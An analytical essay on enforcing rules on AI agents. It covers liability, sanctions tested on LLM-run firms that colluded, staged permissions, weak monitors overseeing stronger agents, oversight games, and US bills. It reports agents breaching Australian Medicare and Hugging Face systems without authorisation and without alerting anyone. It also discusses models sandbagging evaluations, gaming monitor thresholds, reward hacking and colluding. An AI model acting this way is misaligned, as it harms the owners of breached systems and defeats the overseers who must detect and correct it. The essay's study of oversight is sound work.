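Someone must be legally responsible for an AI agent's actions, but deciding who is difficult because one company may design the agent, another may adapt it and a third may use it. Under ordinary agency law, a principal who exercises less control over an agent is less likely to be liable, which could reward owners for not supervising their agents. Kolt suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

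Suppose a developer could prevent one kind of false report by spending $50,000 on retraining, while 1,000 owners would each have to spend $500 on extra checks, or $500,000 in total. Because the developer can prevent the reports for a tenth of the money, it should pay at least part of the penalty. If one owner caused the problem by telling the agent to win by any means, that owner should pay.

Kolt also draws on the American rule that a principal can be liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. That rule covers only foreseeable harm, and he doubts whether this limit suits agents that behave unpredictably. He warns against holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, because careful, well-funded developers might then leave the specialised work to weaker companies.

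So far, officials have targeted the company behind the agents. In August 2026, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the Hugging Face incident and threatened "decisive action". They accused the company of letting an experimental model operate without reasonable controls. The threat of a lawsuit can deter OpenAI, whether or not it could deter the agents.

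Finally, people who find a breach need somewhere to report it and a reason to do so. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human, according to the congressional letter. OpenAI has since begun publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. A public report helps others learn from a breach, but the victim needs to hear about it much sooner.

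### Two incidents and two long delays

An Australian case shows how slowly news of a breach can spread. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

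| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 88 days, and it already knew for 29 of those. It emailed the warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

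In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and accepts that it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

The other long delay came before the attack on Hugging Face. According to dates from the Office of Representative Casar, 32 days passed between the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary and the first of the two alarms, and the tests continued even after that alarm.

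Delays like these would ruin the market's deposit scheme. Suppose the operator detects every false report, but only after 54 days, and an agent files one every five days. By the time the operator detects the first, the agent's owner has collected $110,000, more than the deposit. The operator would also have to hold each deposit for at least 54 days after the owner's last delivery.

The detection rate for these incidents is unknown because nobody knows how many similar breaches remain undiscovered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Two teams could estimate how many breaches such a review misses by searching the same records independently. If one team finds 20 breaches and the other finds 15, with six on both lists, the first team caught six of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all breaches, there are about 50 in total.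 The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the best-hidden ones.

The Medicare agent also shows a kind of failure that Kolt's contrast leaves out. It treated a barrier as something to get around, though it wasn't trying to enrich itself and was clearly capable of finding data. A fine on the company could encourage better training and supervision, while limiting the agent's internet access would have addressed the danger directly.

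### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues propose a more systematic way to attach consequences to what agents do, called a governance graph. It is a public map of the statuses an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another. In one version, an agent starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. It can return to Active through good behaviour or after a fixed period.

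The system has three parts besides the agents:

- The manifest is a machine-readable list of the rules, including what happens to an agent that breaks them.
- The Oracle monitors public evidence, such as prices and action logs, and identifies apparent breaches.
- The Controller moves agents between standings and imposes the sanctions.

Graduated standings provide marginal deterrence, which suspension alone can't provide. But each added standing gives the designer more numbers to choose and participants more places to look for loopholes.

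The mathematics begins with a game in which participant i receives u_i(a) when everyone's actions are a. The institution subtracts a sanction, S_i(a), from anyone who breaks the rules:

u_i^I(a) = u_i(a) − S_i(a).

Suppose a seller gains at most $10,000 by making a false report while everyone else is honest. If a false report always brings a $12,000 sanction, cheating leaves the seller at least $2,000 worse off. Pierucci and colleagues show that if the sanction exceeds every participant's gain from cheating alone, nobody wants to be the first to cheat.

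They also argue that this approach suits large populations. The designer has to check the graph only once, rather than check how every pair of agents might interact, and a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. But what agents can gain by acting together may grow with their number, so a sanction large enough for ten agents may be too small for a thousand.

### Testing sanctions on AI firms

In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival.

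The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times in each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first condition, the firms only sought profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, an Oracle looked for suspicious patterns, a Controller imposed sanctions, and the firms received a notice each round about their standing and how to improve it.

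Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm couldn't produce anything for a fixed period. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion) by comparing the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market with ordinary competition between two firms.

| Result | No rules against collusion | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
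|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the average score for all six combinations. The written ban did little overall, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more under it. The models responded to fines although they had no wealth of their own, which partly addresses Kolt's worry about incentives. Their task was to make a profit, and fines reduced it.

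The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the monitored firms also received fresh advice every round and no condition gave them that advice without the sanctions. A larger concern is that the Oracle checked for specialisation and concentration, which the collusion score also measures. Firms that learned to keep prices high without those patterns would have appeared to have stopped colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

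### Can sanctions make compliance dominant?

Pierucci and colleagues claim that a well-designed institution makes compliance each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do. Their proof shows only that complying is an agent's best choice if all the others comply, which makes universal compliance a Nash equilibrium.

The difference matters when cheating spreads. Suppose a seller gains $10,000 by cheating when rivals are honest, but $18,000 when rivals cheat, because staying honest would then mean losing customers to them. A guaranteed sanction of $12,000 deters cheating in the first case, but in the second it still leaves the seller $6,000 better off cheating. The proof also considers only one agent deviating at a time, while collusion involves several deviating together.

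A larger sanction could make honesty dominant in this example, provided it cost a cheat more than $18,000. But the proof also assumes that the enforcer always detects a breach. At 5% detection, the penalty would have to exceed $360,000, and the market's operator can collect only $100,000. The companion paper does include the probability of detection, and states the requirement as

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where S is the expected loss from sanctions once they begin and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding in each round. This is the deterrence condition again. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 by colluding and $800 by competing. A 35% fine costs it $350, which is enough if detection is certain but not if the chance of detection is one half.

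The results don't suggest that the firms found compliance to be the dominant strategy. The Controller issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 monitored runs involved some enforcement. If every firm had understood from the start that complying was always best, there would have been little to punish. The firms may have been learning, though, since the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average.

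The other conditions on enforcers were easy to meet in the simulation. The Controller deducted fines automatically, so no firm could refuse to pay. It followed fixed rules, refusing 244 requests for suspension because the evidence hadn't lasted long enough. No firm could leave the market, hire a lobbyist or bribe whoever maintained the software.

An enforcer outside the laboratory has to provide all of this. Software is good at carrying out threats, and the Controller can't be swayed by a job offer. But somebody chooses the thresholds, can amend the manifest and can switch the system off, and a large owner will put pressure on that person. Publishing the Oracle's thresholds also lets an agent aim just below them. In Gujarat, where auditors had a reason to please the plants, the pollution readings they reported clustered just below the legal limit.

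### Future permission as the reward

Besides imposing fines and suspensions after a breach, an enforcer can withhold permissions and grant them gradually as an agent earns trust. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, builds a general mathematical framework around this idea. It separates what an agent can do (capability) from what the rules let it do (authorisation). The designer can increase or reduce an agent's authorisation based on its reports and evidence about its behaviour, so the prospect of wider permissions becomes an incentive.

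In the market, suppose trusted agents may sell more valuable goods, which is worth W a week to the owner, and the operator permanently withdraws this permission after proving a false report. With a weekly discount factor of δ, the threat alone deters a single false report if

p × W × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

If W is $2,000 and δ is 0.99, the permission is worth $198,000. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty from losing it is $9,900, just under the $10,000 gain. Adding the deposit raises the expected penalty to $14,900, so the operator meets the deterrence condition without hiring an inspector or asking for a larger deposit.

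The penalty deters cheating only if the permission has enough future value to the owner. If the owner plans to replace the agent in ten weeks and the new agent will have to start again, the permission is worth only about $19,000. The expected penalty, including the deposit, then falls to about $5,900, and cheating becomes profitable again.

Staged permission creates another problem when evaluators use tests to decide how much freedom an agent gets. In the model that Tian builds on, an agent can hide skills it has but can't fake skills it lacks, so a successful test is stronger evidence of what the agent can do than a failed one. If an agent or its developer expects that showing dangerous skills will bring tighter restrictions, a poor result may reflect only deliberate underperformance.

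Tian finds that a designer who knows an agent's abilities and aims perfectly may still need to limit its freedom if the designer can't see what the agent does. In some cases the best plan doesn't increase autonomy steadily over time, so a good record shouldn't automatically earn an agent more freedom.

Tian also assumes that the designer can commit to the whole plan. As with expulsion, the market's operator may be reluctant to demote an agent that brings in large fees. It might also break its promise to a reliable agent by keeping it on probation because the restrictions are convenient. Owners would then have little reason to earn the operator's trust.

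The operator also has to decide who holds the permission. If it belongs to the owner and carries over to new agents, it keeps its value, so the threat of losing it is a stronger deterrent. But a new model may behave quite differently from the one that earned the permission. The operator could let the owner keep the commercial benefits of a good record, such as lower fees, while making each new model pass tests before it handles valuable goods.

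## Judging whether enforcement can keep up with AI capability

A penalty that deters today's AI agents may not deter next year's. A more capable agent can handle larger deals, so each breach may gain its owner more, and the agent may also be better at hiding the breach. Anyone judging a scheme therefore needs to ask how long its penalties will keep deterring breaches, as well as whether they do now.

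### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose the market's operator has repaired its scheme by raising the detection rate to 20%. With a $100,000 deposit, the expected penalty for a false report is $20,000, twice the $10,000 gain. If the gain doubles every year, it matches the expected penalty after one year. Even if the operator caught every false report, the gain would exceed the $100,000 deposit after about 3.3 years.

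In general, if the gain g doubles every D years, a penalty f with a detection rate p keeps deterring for

T = D × log₂(p × f / g)

years. The logarithm counts how many times the gain can double before it equals the expected penalty. With yearly doubling, twice as much detection buys only one more year.

| What happens to the repaired scheme | When false reports start to pay |
|---|---|
| Agents hide better, so detection halves every year | 6 months |
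| Nothing changes except the gain | 1 year |
| The operator doubles detection to 40% | 2 years |
| The operator raises the deposit by 50% a year | 2.4 years |
| The operator detects every false report | 3.3 years |
| The operator doubles the deposit every year | Never, if owners can pay |
| The operator keeps each owner's unverified payments below $20,000 | Never, if detection stays at 20% |

Nobody has measured how fast the gains from such breaches grow, so the yearly doubling is only an illustration. If the gains doubled every three years, the original margin would last three years, and perfect detection would be enough for about ten.

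The operator controls the detection rate, the deposit, the cap on payments and the moves its software permits, but not how capable the agents become or how well they hide. Detection can't rise above 100%, so in the long run the operator has to keep raising the penalty or stop cheating from becoming more profitable. Raising the penalty requires a larger deposit, which would reach $3.2 million after five years of doubling. Capping payments limits the gain from cheating, but it delays honest sellers more each year as their orders grow. A seller whose typical order has grown to $80,000 must wait for several rounds of checks to receive the full payment.

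Setting deposits by formula is safer than deciding them every year, because sellers then have no annual increase to lobby against. If the rules set each owner's deposit at ten times their largest total of unverified payments, a 20% detection rate always gives an expected penalty of twice the gain. Growth can also help the enforcer, because an owner whose honest profits double every year has twice as much to lose from expulsion.

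### A weak monitor for a stronger agent

An operator that can't follow what a very capable agent is doing may use a weaker but more trusted AI model to watch it. Bergemann and colleagues study how much power to give such a monitor when it has a bias of its own. In their model, a preference can be just a consistent pattern in what a system does.

Suppose an agent sets the price of an owner's product. The best price is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $200, and only the agent learns what it is. The agent may be unbiased, or it may prefer a price $30 above the best one. A monitor can see the agent's bias but not the best price, and the monitor prefers a price $10 above the best one. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the actual price and the best price, so a $30 error is nine times as bad as a $10 error.

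The owner can give the monitor one of three powers. With permissions, the monitor either lets the agent choose freely or imposes a fixed price of $150. With delegation, it decides which prices the agent may choose. With rewards, it sets the agent's reward for each price. The table gives the owner's average loss, in squared dollars, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Monitor's power | What the monitor does | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if the agent is biased |
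|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Lets either agent choose freely | 0 | 900 |
| Delegation | Sets a $120 minimum for the unbiased agent and a $190 maximum for the biased one | 27 | 633 |
| Rewards | Steers either agent to $10 above the best price | 100 | 100 |

A fixed price of $150 would give the owner an average loss of 833, so the owner would prefer the monitor to reject the biased agent. The monitor approves the agent anyway because the monitor is also biased toward high prices.

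Permissions are best for the owner if the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%. Delegation is best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%. A more powerful monitor corrects a biased agent better, but it also imposes its own bias on an unbiased agent. If the monitor preferred a price only $5 too high, rewards would already be best at about 4%.

### How a restricted menu makes the monitor honest

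The owner can do better still by limiting which rewards the monitor may choose. Let θ be the best price, b the agent's bias and r the bias that the monitor reports. The menu takes 2r away from the agent's reward for each extra dollar on the price, a, so the agent maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ra,

and chooses a = θ + b − r. An honest report cancels the bias exactly. But the monitor would prefer to report $20 when the bias is $30, because the agent would then charge the extra $10 that the monitor likes.

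To prevent this, the menu also allows two absurd prices, $260 and $40, and bars every other price outside the normal range. It sets the reward for $260 so that the agent chooses that price whenever θ + b − r is above $200. The agent never chooses it after an honest report. If the monitor understates the bias by $10, the agent chooses it whenever the best price is above $190, which is one time in ten. The monitor's average loss is then 303, compared with 100 if it is honest. In the same way, the $40 price deters the monitor from overstating the bias.

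The monitor therefore reports honestly, and the agent charges the best price. The owner doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only an upper limit on it. If that limit is $10, the high price has to be above about $256.

This result is striking, but it requires three strong assumptions. First, the owner must commit to the menu, including the absurd prices. If the monitor expects the owner to step in and cancel a $260 price, the threat fails for the same reason as a threat to expel a seller the market depends on. Second, rewards must be free and unlimited, which is plausible for numbers in a training program but not for money from a $100,000 deposit. Third, the owner must be able to block actions completely. This is possible when the action is setting a price in software, but nobody can list and block every harmful thing an agent might do on the open internet.

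The monitor must also measure the agent's bias accurately. Suppose it is equally likely to read the bias $5 too high or $5 too low, and reports what it reads. Under the menu that is ideal with a perfect monitor, the agent then chooses an absurd price 5% of the time, and the owner's average loss rises from zero to about 219. With the same small errors, the unrestricted rewards would be the better choice, with a loss of 125.

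Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a monitor might detect bias by reading the agent's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How well weaker overseers do in tests

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in ability between it and the model it oversees. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven.

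In one study, language models played four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it. The study fitted lines showing how each side's skill rose with general ability, and used them to estimate the overseer's chance of success at a gap of 400 points.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
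| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to work, so if each of three checks works 80% of the time, the whole chain works 51% of the time.

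The games differed in who benefited from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more, mainly because they wrote more working backdoors, not because those backdoors were harder to spot. An enforcer can therefore improve its chances by choosing the kind of check, and may do better by making an agent defend its work against a critic than by searching the finished work for hidden flaws.

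These percentages are extrapolated from simple games played by models that the researchers had told to misbehave. A 10% chance of catching a breach would be just enough to deter a false report in the original market, but it would be far too low if one successful breach let an AI system escape human control, because no penalty could follow.

Later results are more encouraging about ordinary mistakes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors that could step in while another agent was working. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with published weights, improved results by 27.5 points after a deduction for interruptions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash improved them by 29.1. Both scored at least six points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, though some differences between supervisors were not statistically significant. The two top scorers also reasoned at much greater length at each checkpoint, so how much an overseer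 reasons may matter as much as its size.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers caught more than 99% of errors, but their rejection rate for correct work rose by 21 percentage points when they saw a more detailed record of how the agent had done it. They were always shown the evidence of each error, so the experiment doesn't show that they could find one an agent had hidden. False alarms also weaken deterrence. If 21% of the honest sellers whom the operator checked lost their deposits, the expected penalty for lying would exceed the expected penalty for honesty by $15,800 instead of $20,000. The margin would then last about eight months instead of a year.

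Researchers have also used debate to train models. According to Bergemann and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has a second model criticise an answer before an AI judge rewards it. They report that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the same kind of help for judges weaker than the model they reward, and notes that critics sometimes invent problems.

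Companies may not be using these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such an oversight protocol in production. Developers do apply related controls to running agents, but nobody has yet produced a complete argument that these controls make a powerful, possibly misaligned model safe to deploy.

### Why enforcers might stay ahead

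A developer has more control over a model than a tax inspector has over a taxpayer. It holds the weights, chooses the training and supplies the computing power, so it can run copies of the model through many simulated tests before release, try to adjust its character, and withdraw it later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

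This advantage belongs to the developer, who may not want to use it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that hand more decisions to AI. An outside enforcer therefore needs the power to make the developer use the advantage.

A developer also loses control of a model's weights when it publishes them. AISI reports on its website that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer keeps its best model closed, other people may therefore have only a few months to prepare for a similar open model, which nobody can withdraw.

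Enforcers can use AI as well. If the cost of a reliable inspection halves every year, the operator can go from checking 20% of reports to checking all of them in a little over two years without spending more. Once every report is being checked, the operator can use further savings to make each check more thorough. Falling costs therefore help a great deal with frequent small frauds, but less when agents learn to produce false evidence that passes every check.

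Agents might also watch one another, which would let oversight grow with the number of agents. This works best if they have different aims and make different mistakes. Two checking models that each miss 20% of breaches will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones.

### Collusion and dependence

Copies of the same model are the most likely to make the same mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Panickssery and others in which a language model evaluating outputs recognised its own and scored them more favourably. The paper suggests requiring the checker to use a different model from the agent, which would reduce both this favouritism and the chance that copies of one model collude. This is sensible, though models from different companies may still share weaknesses if their developers trained them on similar material.

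Tirole's remedy of outbidding the bribe is hard to apply to AI agents, because the operator may not know what would count as a bribe. Two agents might trade favours over many tasks, or the checking agent might have been trained to approve of the same things as the agent it checks. Random checks by a third party help in either case, because they don't depend on knowing the agents' motives.

People can also lose the ability to do those checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that users mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes assume that an agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they miss errors in work that looks right.

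If one company supplies both the sellers' AI agents and the operator's AI inspectors, suspending that company would stop the inspections as well as the trade. The operator could keep a second supplier and have people redo a few hundred cases a month by hand. Both measures would look wasteful in a year with few problems, so the operator should set their budget in advance.

### States that no longer need their citizens

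Governments back most other enforcers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* examines who holds governments to account. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the courts and government offices.

AI could weaken each of these ties without a sudden takeover. If AI does most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated police wouldn't refuse orders, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. If AI systems write and interpret laws, people may struggle to understand the rules they live under. Elections could continue but change little, as in a captured democracy.

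Citizens could keep all their legal rights and still lose most of their power to punish a government if AI companies replaced them as its main taxpayers. Suppose a government would gain $5 billion from a policy that most citizens hate. Citizens pay $80 billion of its $100 billion in taxes, and they can withhold a tenth of what they pay by striking or evading. The policy would then cost the government $8 billion, so the deterrence condition is met and the government holds back. If AI companies come to pay $90 billion of the same total, the citizens' resistance would cost only $1 billion, and the policy becomes worthwhile.

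Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that institutions built while citizens are still powerful may survive.

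*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human power declines. That assumption could be wrong, since a society whose institutions are failing may also struggle to build chips and power stations. But such a breakdown would do little to help citizens. The accounts' argument seems strong as a description of how incentives would shift, but much weaker as a forecast of how far or how fast they would shift.

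*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, and should do so before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The timing makes sense for the same reason that the market's operator should demand large bonds before its owners grow. But a token tax alone would make a state more dependent on AI revenue. To protect citizens, the law would also have to give them a share of the revenue that the government couldn't easily withhold.

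### Three proposals in Congress

American lawmakers have begun to write rules for the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

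| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | Strongest provision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Depends on how independent the verifiers are |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |

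The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so states can still enforce them if a federal regulator is captured. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

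Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require a licence for advanced models, so the regulator could stop a dangerous one before its developer published the weights.

The SAFE AI Act protects the most conditions. Its evaluators would work for the government, so companies couldn't choose their own inspectors. They would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, adds that the act would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

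The draft would also let the regulator limit capability growth and require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three that directly affects how fast a safety margin disappears.

The delay is a serious flaw. In the market, a gain that doubles every year grows from $10,000 to about $28,000 in 18 months, exceeding the $20,000 expected penalty. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but officials would have to use it before most of the new inspections had begun.

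Congress may take much longer than that to pass anything. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. An industry that spent heavily on the midterms will also lobby over the details. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. That is quick, but if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the requirement repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

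### Matching policies to conditions

A policy is easier to judge once we know which condition it protects. The table covers the main provisions of the three proposals and some other ideas.

| Policy | Condition it protects | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and evaluations | The enforcer sees breaches | Agents that hide evidence or underperform in tests |
| Developer liability | The enforcer collects penalties | Harm greater than the developer's wealth |
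| Government evaluators | Inspectors stay loyal | Hopes of a job at the company |
| Emergency halts | The enforcer carries out its threats | Customers who depend on the model |
| State laws alongside federal ones | Participants can't change the rules | Lobbying for a later federal override |
| Approval before release | Participants can't leave with a dangerous model | Developers in other countries |
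| Limits on capability growth | All of these have time to adapt | Capabilities that nobody can measure well |

An emergency halt also has to be technically possible. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Maintaining such a switch is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, but somebody must be willing to use it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

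Support for slowing development has grown inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues think it may be good to start with domestic rules, which they argue would also slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers follow American ones, but a long American slowdown would give them time to learn to advance on their own.

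Engels and colleagues give a formula that shows what a slower pace could be worth. If each new generation of models has a chance p of causing a permanent loss of control, and a generation arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

years. With a 5% risk per generation and a new generation every six months, that takes about 6.8 years. With one generation a year, it takes 13.5. The gain is smaller if developers save up their improvements and make each generation a bigger jump, since the risk per generation would then rise. A limit on growth should therefore apply to how much capabilities increase in a year, however many models a company releases.
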